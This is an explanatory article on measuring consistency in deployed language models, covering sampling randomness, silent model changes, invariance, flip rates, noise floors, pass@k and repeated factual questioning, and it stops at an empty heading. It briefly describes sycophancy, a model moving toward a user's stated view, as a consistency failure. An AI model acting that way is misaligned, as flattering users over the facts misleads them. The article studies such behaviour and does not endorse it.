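# Consistency and Capability in Deployed Language Models

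## What does it mean for a language model to be consistent?

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of writing to continue text. Companies turn these programs into assistants through further training, called post-training. A model is consistent if it gives the same answer, judgment, refusal or line of reasoning when only irrelevant features of the situation change. Capability is how well a model performs tasks, which researchers usually report as average success on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. A very capable model can still answer two people differently because one of them phrased the question another way, had been chatting for an hour, or sounded annoyed.

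In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline's customer-service agent (a model that acts through software tools) that approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two. Each of the five replies might look sensible on its own, so a grader has to compare them to find the inconsistency.

### How a deployed model produces an answer

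Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that stay fixed from one conversation to the next in ordinary use. The context varies between conversations. It is everything the model receives before it answers, including the operator's instructions, the earlier turns, any documents and the question itself. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token. The software adds that token to the context and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

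Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of drawing token *i* as

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters each choice. Suppose only two tokens are in play, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model produces "yes" 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at 2 it is 62%. So one person can get a yes and the next a no from the same weights and the same context, with no malfunction anywhere. An early draw also has long effects, since every later token depends on it. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* warns developers that outputs may differ from request to request by default, and offers them a seed (a number that steers the random draws) for partial control. Runs can differ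 even at temperature zero, for reasons to do with hardware and server load.

Two people who use "the same model" seldom give it the same context. One company has the model sell insurance and instructs it through a system prompt, which comes before the user's first message. Another connects it to a search engine and a database. Users may also be at different points in a conversation, such as the first question or the ninetieth. OpenAI ranks the developer's instructions above the user's messages in its guide for developers, so text the user never sees can take priority over what the user typed.

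A model's name may not identify one set of weights. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, "gpt-5.6" is an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol. The company's guide advises developers to tie their products to a dated snapshot because snapshots within one family can produce different results. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that providers also make changes without notice for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons.

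To count such changes, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which ten providers serve models to other software. They recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply and logged a suspected change when those probabilities moved far outside their usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints of seven providers. None occurred on the 19 OpenAI endpoints in the sample, and 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and where users might expect the most stability. The changes remain unconfirmed. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and when the researchers asked about earlier cases, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*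 (2026) cites as a precedent an older finding that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed over several months, but that finding is weaker evidence of silent change because it compared openly different versions. System prompts can also change unannounced. In 2025 an altered system prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the platform X three times. The company blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

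### Consistency as invariance

In mathematics a quantity is invariant under a change if it comes out the same afterwards, as the area of a triangle does when someone rotates it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, carry the idea over to language models:

$$f(g(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ is the model's output and $g$ is some change to the input. To apply the definition, a researcher chooses a change that should not matter, decides what counts as the same output, and checks whether the output stays the same after the change. The changes that Pres and colleagues list include rewording, irrelevant facts about the user, prompt length and misleading cues. They treat sycophancy, which is moving toward a view because the user holds it, as a failure of invariance because the output changes when the user's stated preference changes.

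A model is therefore consistent only with respect to a particular set of changes. A model that gives the same answer when a question is reworded may still change its answer when the user shows disapproval.

The equation needs some care in use. Because software samples the answers, the identical prompt can yield two different outputs, and strict equality then fails although nothing has changed. Researchers therefore compare many runs, or compare probabilities directly, and they need to know the noise floor, the rate at which answers change when they simply run the identical prompt again. For bias, Pres and colleagues would like to see

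$$P(\cdot \mid b, q) \approx P(\cdot \mid b', q)$$

where $q$ is a question, $b$ is a chat history that reveals the user's background, and $b'$ is the same history with the background swapped. The approximate sign is doing honest work there.

A program could also satisfy the definition under every possible change by replying "I can't help with that" to every message. Pres and colleagues call such solutions degenerate, and they would reward helpfulness alongside consistency to steer models away from them. A consistency score is of little use without a separate measure of answer quality.

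Researchers also have to choose which aspect of the output should stay the same. It may be a factual answer, such as the year of a treaty. It may be a value, in which case a model that condemns a lie in one telling of a story should condemn the same lie in another. It may be a boundary, a limit on what the model will say or do, which shows in its refusals and in whether it keeps to the authorised task. Or it may be the reasoning structure, which is the premises, considerations and steps the model uses, and their order. A model can be consistent in one of these aspects but not in another. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a coding agent that always succeeds at adding input checks to a login form, but starts with the visible page on one run and with the tests on another.

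Other authors divide the field differently. *Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues*, an online survey, has seven categories, including the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, and the soundness of benchmarks themselves. It also counts hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods, as a consistency issue, on the grounds that a model which hallucinates 20% of the time on a topic is inconsistent. Under the invariance definition, such a model is inconsistent only if the falsehoods come and go when someone repeats or rewords the same question. A model that gives the same invented date every time is consistent but wrong. The survey acknowledges this possibility elsewhere, as its reason for excluding pure accuracy from its scope.

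### Wanted and unwanted variation

A sample request in OpenAI's guide combines the instruction "Talk like a pirate" with a question about whether semicolons are optional in JavaScript. The developer wants a completely different style but the same fact about JavaScript. Most real cases also call for some parts of the answer to change and others to stay the same. Answers can vary when a user asks for role-play, brings new evidence or changes the question, but they shouldn't vary when the only difference is the wording, the order of multiple-choice options or the user's mood.

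Pres and colleagues have a second equation for changes that *should* carry through to the output, which they call equivariance:

$$f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$$

If someone doubles the number of apples in an arithmetic problem about total weight, then $g'$ doubles the answer. A model that still gave the old total would pass a test of invariance but be wrong. Some uses also require varied output. Rabanser and colleagues mention brainstorming, where giving the same list of ideas every time would be a defect. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, mention models that stand in for a population of users, for example on a simulated social network.

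Sorting changes into the two groups requires judging which features are relevant, which quickly becomes difficult. Moore and colleagues compared answers to related questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. They expected less agreement there than between paraphrases, since a person may object to euthanasia morally and still not want to ban it. They also read through 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics and threw out three that subtly altered the meaning. In one rejected pair, the first wording asked whether providing a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants was the government's *responsibility*, and the second asked only whether the government should provide one. A thoughtful respondent could say no to the first and yes to the second without being inconsistent.

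Automatic checks reduce the number of paraphrases that change a question's meaning, but don't eliminate them. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one model to judge whether every paraphrase requested exactly the same information and another to check whether each version implied the other. People who then judged about 1,250 of the pairs reached 92 to 98% agreement, depending on the dataset. That is good, but a few pairs in a hundred may still ask different questions and so need different answers.

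The same feature can also be relevant to one part of an answer and not another. For example, a patient's distress is a reason to use a gentler tone but not to change the dose of a drug. Pres and colleagues would let a model adapt to the values of the user's group, but only if the user supplied or agreed to that profile. They would not let the model infer it from protected attributes such as race. They want users within a group to get matching answers, and they don't want the model to impose one group's values on another when the groups disagree. Someone who thinks moral questions have the same answer for everyone will reject this arrangement as inconsistent, whereas Pres and colleagues consider it respectful. This dispute is over what to choose for $g$, which the mathematics does not determine.

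### Neighbouring ideas

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, whereas consistency is agreement among the answers, whether or not they are right. Capability is how well a model performs tasks, and a model with a high average score may still give different answers from one run to the next. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before, a ratio that can stay at 1 if as many answers become right as become wrong. They use "consistency" only for repeated runs under identical conditions, while the invariance definition also covers rewording. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this definition can be applied to agents yet, because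 nobody has specified what counts as a failure or what demands the agents will face.

Logical coherence means that answers to different questions do not contradict one another. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for testing the personality that models display, used 38 pairs of questionnaire items with similar meanings and 73 pairs with opposed meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". Models did well on the similar pairs but poorly on the opposed ones. A model that agreed with both statements about trust on every run would be consistent across runs but not logically coherent.

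### Four invented models

Suppose four models, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, each answer the same ten questions five times. Ash gets the same eight questions right in every run and repeats the same wrong answers to the other two. Birch also misses two questions per run, but a different two each time, so it misses every question exactly once over the five runs. Cedar gets the same two questions right in every run and repeats the same wrong answers to the other eight. Elm gets two right per run, a different two each time, and its wrong answers to a given question vary from run to run.

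| Model | Average accuracy | Score in each run | Questions right in all five runs | Questions right at least once | Questions on which the answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash: right and steady | 80% | 8 of 10 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Birch: right on average, erratic | 80% | 8 of 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Cedar: wrong and steady | 20% | 2 of 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Elm: wrong and erratic | 20% | 2 of 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

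Ash and Birch have the same average accuracy, as do Cedar and Elm. Rerunning the whole benchmark and comparing totals does not reveal how the models in each pair differ, because each model gets the same total every time. Seeing the difference requires comparing the runs question by question. It also helps to compare the answers as well as the marks, because a model that gives five different wrong dates looks consistent to a grader who records only "wrong".

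Ash is easier to work with than Birch because its owner can identify the two questions it gets wrong once and send them to a person. Rabanser and colleagues make this argument about two agents that both succeed 60% of the time. Birch could get any question wrong on a single try. But if a user asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, Birch gets all ten right and Ash still gets only eight, so an erratic model is not always the worse choice. Cedar is the most misleading model, because someone who asks it again to check will get the same wrong answer and may take it for confirmation, while Elm's answers change, which at least gives the user a reason to doubt them.

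Real models show a milder version of the pattern. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks of facts and mathematics, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5%. But depending on the model and benchmark, the answers to up to 23% of questions switched between correct and incorrect, and up to 47% of sets of paraphrases received conflicting answers. The newest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, date from 2025, so the figures may not describe current models.

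A model that got all fifty answers right would necessarily be consistent, so some people conclude that enough capability will make it redundant to measure consistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept this logic but argue that it matters little in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks for agents and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models master the old ones.

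## How is consistency measured?

Researchers measure consistency by asking a model the same question several times, with variations that shouldn't affect the answer, and counting how often the answer changes. The hard part is determining how much of the change the variations caused, because a model can also give different answers to identical prompts.

### The test procedure

The tester first chooses the items, usually from a benchmark with known answers. This choice limits what the result covers. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues took almost 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. They left out GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, because they thought it impractical to paraphrase such technical material.

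The tester then chooses how to alter the prompt. If the question is which year the Suez Canal opened, the tester can send it again unchanged (a rerun), reword it, shuffle the multiple-choice options, translate it into French, or place it after ten messages about holiday plans. The tester can also reply "Are you sure?" to the answer. This last alteration is a little different because a sensible respondent may treat a challenge as weak evidence of a mistake. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) uses "randomness inconsistency" for changes in the answer between reruns and "paraphrase inconsistency" for changes between wordings.

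It helps to change one thing at a time. Lunardi and colleagues kept the answer options in their original order when they reworded the questions, so a changed answer could not be due to the order. The strength of the rewording also matters. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, with a choice of four strengths. The mildest swaps in synonyms and changes the formality. The "naturalistic" setting, which they used for their main results, adds typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Because "paraphrase" can refer to any of these, it is unwise to compare two studies' figures without checking how heavily each one reworded its questions.

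Next the tester collects several answers under each condition. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) studied how many are enough, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges (models that grade the output of other models). Each judge compared 29 pairs of answers, fifty times per pair. On average it took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the fifty-run majority with 95% probability, and 15 for the most variable questions. The paired answers were deliberately close in quality, so clearer cases should need fewer runs.

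Finally, the tester scores the agreement. For labels such as "safe" or "B", the tester only checks whether the two match. For free text, a person or another model has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

The definition of a score also needs checking, because the same name can refer to different quantities. A flip rate is usually the share of items on which the answer changes after a given alteration. Yagubyan uses the name for the share of runs that go against the majority verdict, which averaged 13.6%. If 7 of 50 runs go against the majority, Yagubyan's rate is 14%, but two runs picked at random disagree about 25% of the time. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the 13.6% may reflect a preference for the first answer.

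### Subtracting the noise floor

If a judge changes 8% of its verdicts when someone rewords its instructions, that sounds like sensitivity to wording. But if it changes 7% of them when nobody rewords anything, the wording accounts for very little. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, therefore report an excess flip rate:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

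$P_{\text{flip}}$ is the flip rate after rewording, and $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the noise floor, which was estimated by running the identical prompt three times at temperature zero. The judges read a written safety policy and a record of an agent's actions, and returned "safe" or "unsafe". When the policy was reworded, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9% of its verdicts, against a noise floor of 6.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 4.3%, against a noise floor of 0.7%. Subtracting the noise floors leaves 1.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so Claude Haiku 4.5 is the more sensitive of the two to wording.

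Subtraction can also hide an effect. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) sent each of 880 items to 25 judges four times, twice under each of two wordings of the instructions. They subtracted the rate at which verdicts matched on reruns from the rate at which they matched across wordings. When the task was to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, Claude Haiku's ratings matched 79.2% of the time across wordings and 99.8% on reruns, a loss of 20.6 percentage points. In one of DeepSeek V4 Flash's two entries, the ratings matched 62.8% of the time across wordings and 63.0% on reruns, a loss of 0.2 points.

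The DeepSeek model's ratings varied so much on reruns that rewording could reduce its agreement only slightly. The small difference therefore doesn't show that the model is robust to rewording. A judge that answered yes or no by tossing a coin would match its own verdict half the time under any wording, so its loss would be zero.

Bellibatlu and colleagues deal with this by interpreting only results where rerun agreement is at least 0.90. They chose this threshold after a pilot in which a wrongly set parameter held rerun agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect. They acknowledge that the threshold affects the results, because rerun agreement is part of the score. The average loss on the coherence task is 0.181 with the threshold and 0.158 without it, but their conclusions hold either way. They also warn that 36 of their 87 interpretable results are smaller than the smallest effect the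 test could reliably detect, so those results don't show that wording has no effect.

### Outcome consistency

With agents, researchers often record only whether each run succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues turn such records into a score from 0 to 1, called outcome consistency:

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2\hat p_1 - 1)^2 + (2\hat p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2\hat p_T - 1)^2}{T}$$

$T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of the $K$ runs of task $t$ that succeeded. The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, which is $p(1-p)$ when the success rate is $p$. The variance reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$.

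A task with a success rate of 0.5 scores 0, and one with a success rate of 0.8 scores 0.6 squared, or 0.36. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, because both results are equally uniform. The score is not a percentage of anything a user would count, so 0.36 is not as harsh as it may look for an agent that succeeds four times in five.

The squaring has to be done separately for each task. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half has an outcome consistency of 1, but putting its overall success rate of 0.5 into the formula would give 0.

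The score is also too high when there are few runs. The observed rate $\hat p$ scatters around the true rate $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/K$, so $2\hat p - 1$ has mean $2p-1$ and variance $4p(1-p)/K$. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(2\hat p-1)^2\right] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

and the last term is the bias. Take an agent that succeeds on a coin flip, with $p = 0.5$, and run it five times. Its true consistency is 0, but its expected score is $4 \times 0.25 / 5 = 0.2$.

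Counting the cases also gives an average of 0.2. Five runs split 5–0 (either way) with probability 2/32 and score 1, split 4–1 with probability 10/32 and score 0.36, and split 3–2 with probability 20/32 and score 0.04. No split of five runs can score 0.

The bias is largest for the most erratic agents and disappears for perfectly uniform ones, so it makes agents look more alike than they are. With five runs, true scores of 0 and 0.36 become expected scores of 0.2 and about 0.49. If all agents get the same number of runs, their expected scores keep the same order as their true scores. Twenty runs would reduce the coin-flipper's bias to 0.05.

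Replacing a measured score $C$ with $(KC-1)/(K-1)$ also removes the bias, but a 3–2 split then scores −0.2, which is awkward for a scale that is supposed to start at 0. Rabanser and colleagues use the uncorrected variance, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. In their published paper, they thank four readers for finding a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so their scores are best quoted from the published version.

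### Success at least once and success every time

Two other common measures are pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all $k$ succeed. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If an agent succeeds on each independent attempt with probability $p = 0.8$, its chance of succeeding at least once in $k = 5$ attempts (pass@5) is $1 - 0.2^5$, or about 0.9997, and its chance of succeeding on all five (pass^5) is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. A company could truthfully report either number for the same agent.

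Pass@5 measures how often at least one of five attempts succeeds, and pass^5 measures how often all five do. Two invented models, Ash and Birch, both average 80% correct, but Ash scores 80% on both measures, while Birch scores 100% on pass@5 and 0% on pass^5. Which measure matters depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer who can run automatic tests on five attempts and keep one that works cares about pass@5. An airline whose agent handles five refund requests cares about pass^5, because each customer gets only one attempt.

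Pass^k also has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. If an agent always succeeds on one task and succeeds 60% of the time on another, its average success rate is again 0.8, but its pass^5 is about 0.54 instead of 0.33. Pass^k depends on ability as well as consistency. An agent that fails every time has a pass^k of 0 but an outcome consistency of 1, so it's worth reporting both measures.

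### Comparing sequences of actions

Two successful runs may reach the same result by different routes, which matters to whoever has to audit them. Rabanser and colleagues compare the routes in two ways. The first looks at how often each type of action occurs and ignores the order. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two frequency distributions $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

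$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

The sum runs over the types of action $a$. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the two runs have identical frequencies and 1 when they have no type of action in common. The second measure depends on the order of actions. It is the edit distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other) divided by the length of the longer sequence. For both measures, the consistency score is 1 minus the average over all pairs of runs.

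Suppose a coding agent does the same job three times. In run 1 it reads a file, edits it and runs the tests. In run 2 it runs the tests, then reads the file and edits it. In run 3 it reads the file, then edits it twice.

| Runs compared | Divergence of frequencies | Frequency score | Edit distance ÷ length | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
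| 2 and 3 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 2/3 | 0.33 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.86 | 5/9 | 0.44 |

Runs 1 and 2 contain the same actions, so their frequency score is perfect even though the order differs. Runs 1 and 3 differ by one substitution and are closer in order, but run 3 includes no test, which a reviewer would probably mind more than a change in order. Neither number measures the quality of the work. The frequency score counts only types of action, so editing the right file and editing the wrong one score the same.

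Rabanser and colleagues score resource use separately, based on how widely time, money and tool calls vary relative to their averages. Their example is an agent that uses 1,000 tokens for one request and 50,000 for an identical one, which would make budgeting very hard.

### How a score can mislead

A paraphrase may change the question. Rabanser and colleagues print a sample task that asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A supposedly equivalent rewording mentions France and names Paris, which removes most of the reasoning. A model that failed the original and passed the rewording would look inconsistent only because the second question was easier. In an earlier version of JudgeSense, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after review, one instruction reversed the meaning of the yes and no answers, which raised every judge's measured disagreement.

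Human checking reduces the problem. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare policies before and after rewording on six features, including the strength of each obligation and the list of exceptions, and accepted a rewording only if all three found all six unchanged. About 97% passed at the first attempt, and the rest were replaced until they passed. Even so, in three of the four main judges, moving a policy's exceptions to the front caused more flips than the other rewordings that kept the meaning. Weng and colleagues concede that the move may change which obligation stands out to a reader, so it may not be entirely irrelevant.

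Automatic graders can also fail to read an answer. In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash returned badly formatted verdicts for 153 pairs. The excess flip rate is 7.6% if these pairs are left out and 26.6% if each one is counted as a flip. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because a malformed reply causes trouble for whoever runs the software but doesn't show that the model's verdict on the agent's safety changed. Bellibatlu and colleagues record refusals and unreadable replies separately for a similar reason.

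Always giving the same answer, which Pres and colleagues call a degenerate solution, also distorts real tests. In the withdrawn version of JudgeSense, the better candidate always came first, so a judge that answered "A" to everything looked the same as an excellent one, and most judges scored 1.000. The new version shows every pair in both orders. A judge that always answers "A" is still perfectly consistent across wordings, but its accuracy falls to 50%, which distinguishes it from an excellent judge.

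Something similar probably happened with four of the weakest of the 34 models that Lunardi and colleagues tested. These four have identical accuracy on each of the six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as we would expect if they all always picked the same option number. Paraphrasing the questions would then not change their answers.

A correction for chance agreement, Cohen's kappa, helps with milder cases:

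$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each answer occurs. If a judge says yes at random 95% of the time, two of its runs agree on 90.5% of items, but its kappa is 0. For a judge that always says yes the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which is at least a warning.

A better safeguard is to add changes that *should* alter the answer. Weng and colleagues gave their judges a strict policy and then a lenient one, and 32 to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. A judge that ignored the policy would have passed the rewording test but failed this one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge that did badly on a similar test, in which a model rewrote each grading criterion for 1,000 health conversations to mean its opposite. The judge correctly reversed its verdict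 in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's, so someone who looked only at how rarely its verdicts changed might have called it reliable.

Forced choices can also distort results. Yagubyan's judges rated each answer separately on a ten-point scale, and the average gap between paired answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. When asked which answer was better, the same judges usually named a winner, but on some pairs the winner kept changing. This may happen more because the two answers are nearly equal and the question calls for a winner than because the judge is unstable. Multiple-choice surveys of a model's values have the same weakness, since the options may leave out the answer the model would give in its own words.

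### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

For several years researchers reported that small changes in a prompt's wording could move a model's benchmark score by tens of points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the scoring methods caused much of this variation. Many earlier studies either searched the reply for an answer in a fixed format or compared the probabilities the model gave the listed options. Both methods can mark a correct answer wrong because it came in an unexpected form.

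Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the replies in two ways, with the old method and with a model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the old scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, the old method gave results about as stable as the judge's.

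This is strong evidence that bad scoring exaggerated the problem, but weaker evidence that the answers themselves are stable, because a steady average can hide flips, as it does for Birch. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The twelve answers were all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions. On the other 27% (48% on GPQA), at least one template changed the result. Automatic grading errors can't explain these changes, because people did the marking. One differing answer in twelve is enough to count a question as changed, so the flip rate between any two templates is lower.

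In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue that models really are sensitive to how a question is written. They altered the questions of eight benchmarks with typos, split words, stray quotation marks, irrelevant additions and paraphrases. A model and human experts found that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked kept all the information needed to answer. The researchers then divided the variance in correctness into a part due to differences in difficulty between questions and a part due to models answering the same question correctly under one alteration and incorrectly under another. The second part made up roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

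Alterations that account for half of the variance may still rarely change a model's marks. For a model with 95% accuracy, the total variance is only 0.0475, and if half of it comes from the alterations, two randomly chosen versions of a question get different marks about 5% of the time. At 50% accuracy, the same share means the marks differ 25% of the time. Romanou and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so they could not subtract a noise floor, and they describe their figure as an upper bound. They asked for only the answer letter on multiple-choice questions, so some of the errors could still be formatting errors.

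The two sides disagree less about paraphrases than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Brittlebench*, the worst paraphrase condition lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.38 percentage points, while the worst of the typos and other word-level changes lowered it by 6.49. For GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, the drops were 5.66 and 9.32 points. Hua and colleagues tested reworded templates and different answer formats but not typos, so their results can't rule out the larger effect of word-level changes.

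Findings about how stable rankings are also depend on which models are compared. Lunardi and colleagues found that rankings stayed fairly stable when they paraphrased the questions, but their 34 models ranged from 24% to 87% accuracy. Across a range that wide, models with similar accuracy can swap places without changing the overall order much. Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but they counted even one swap among the six as a change.

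A model used as a grader may itself be inconsistent, a point Bellibatlu and colleagues raise in reply to Hua and colleagues. The judges Bellibatlu and colleagues tested could return only a few fixed labels, so loose matching of free text could not inflate the result, and rewording the instructions still reduced agreement on all four tasks. After they allowed for the tendency of models from one company to share weaknesses, two of the four losses were clearly larger than 0.02, which they had set as the smallest loss that matters in practice. Those losses were 0.181 for rating coherence and 0.057 for judging whether a statement is true. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer to compare with, which is an easier task than rating coherence, and using a different judge barely changed their results.

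Weng and colleagues accept the criticism of crude scoring, but still find that rewordings caused more flips than reruns did in three of their four small judges. In GPT-5.6 Sol, the one frontier model they tested, rewordings caused no more flips than reruns. They still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its flips occurred on clear-cut cases under rewordings that kept the meaning. They calculated that percentage without subtracting the flips expected from reruns alone, so for this model it may be mostly noise.

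## Does a model keep the same factual beliefs when nobody is arguing with it?

A model's worldview is the set of factual claims it endorses and the links among them. Researchers often call these claims beliefs, which is convenient as long as the word isn't taken to mean that a model believes things the way a person does. If a model changes its answer to a factual question when nobody has disputed it, it is hard to say which answer, if either, belongs to its worldview.

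### Asking again

The simplest test is to repeat the question. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management journal articles. Each hypothesis was that one thing causes or influences another. The researchers asked ChatGPT ten times, with an identical prompt, whether each hypothesis was true or false, and compared the answers with the article's findings. They ran the test in mid-2024 with GPT-3.5 and again in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini.

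| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses judged correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses judged wrongly all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with mixed answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Accuracy on hypotheses the research did not support | 13.6% | 16.4% |

ChatGPT's 2025 consistency figure is 86.8%, the share of hypotheses on which it gave the same answer all ten times, whether right or wrong. SciTechDaily reported that it was consistent in only about 73% of cases, but that figure is the share it judged correctly all ten times. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Cicek recalls several hypotheses that ChatGPT called true five times and false five times.

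Average accuracy would have shown almost none of this, because in 2025 it stayed between 78% and 81% in all ten rounds. The share of hypotheses that ChatGPT always got wrong did not change between the two years, so the whole gain in consistency came from an increase in the share it always got right.

The last row of the table shows that GPT-5 mini called about five in six of the unsupported hypotheses true, which suggests that it leans strongly toward "true" whatever the hypothesis claims. This complicates the result, because a model with that leaning seldom gives the other answer and so seldom contradicts itself.

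Cicek and colleagues don't report how many hypotheses were unsupported, but their figures set a limit. Let $s$ be the share that the research supported. Even if GPT-5 mini judged all of those correctly, its overall accuracy of 80% requires

$$s + 0.164\,(1-s) = 0.80$$

which gives $s \approx 0.76$. Any mistakes on supported hypotheses would push $s$ higher. So a program that printed "true" every time would have scored at least 76% for accuracy and 100% for consistency.

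This also makes the study's correction for guessing too small. Cicek and colleagues reduce the 80% to an "effective" 60% by assuming that a guesser gets half the answers right. Cohen's kappa instead accounts for how often each answer occurs, and it would be only about 0.16 if, for example, 80% of the hypotheses were supported.

It's less clear what the changed answers show about factual beliefs. The model was judging hypotheses about consumer behaviour, not simple facts such as the year a canal opened, and a model that has no record of the article has to predict the result. If the prompt allows only "true" or "false", a mixture of the two may be the only way it can express uncertainty. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a published finding may be wrong. GPT-5 mini was also the small version of a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

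From mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many of the answers were reliable, but that there were clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases". In one of them, a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

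TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several of them answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. They had also won it in 2022, so that answer was correct until the 2025 win. The chatbots probably searched the web sometimes and relied on what they had learned in training at other times, though an unannounced change of model could have the same effect.

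Comparing answers across days is also difficult because the facts can change. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, so a chatbot that named Starmer every day for ten weeks would have been consistent, but wrong for most of that time. DeepSeek still named Starmer on 15 September. Full Fact's results are best read as examples of what users may encounter, because 22 questions and a few clear failures are not enough to estimate how often answers change.

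### Asking in other words

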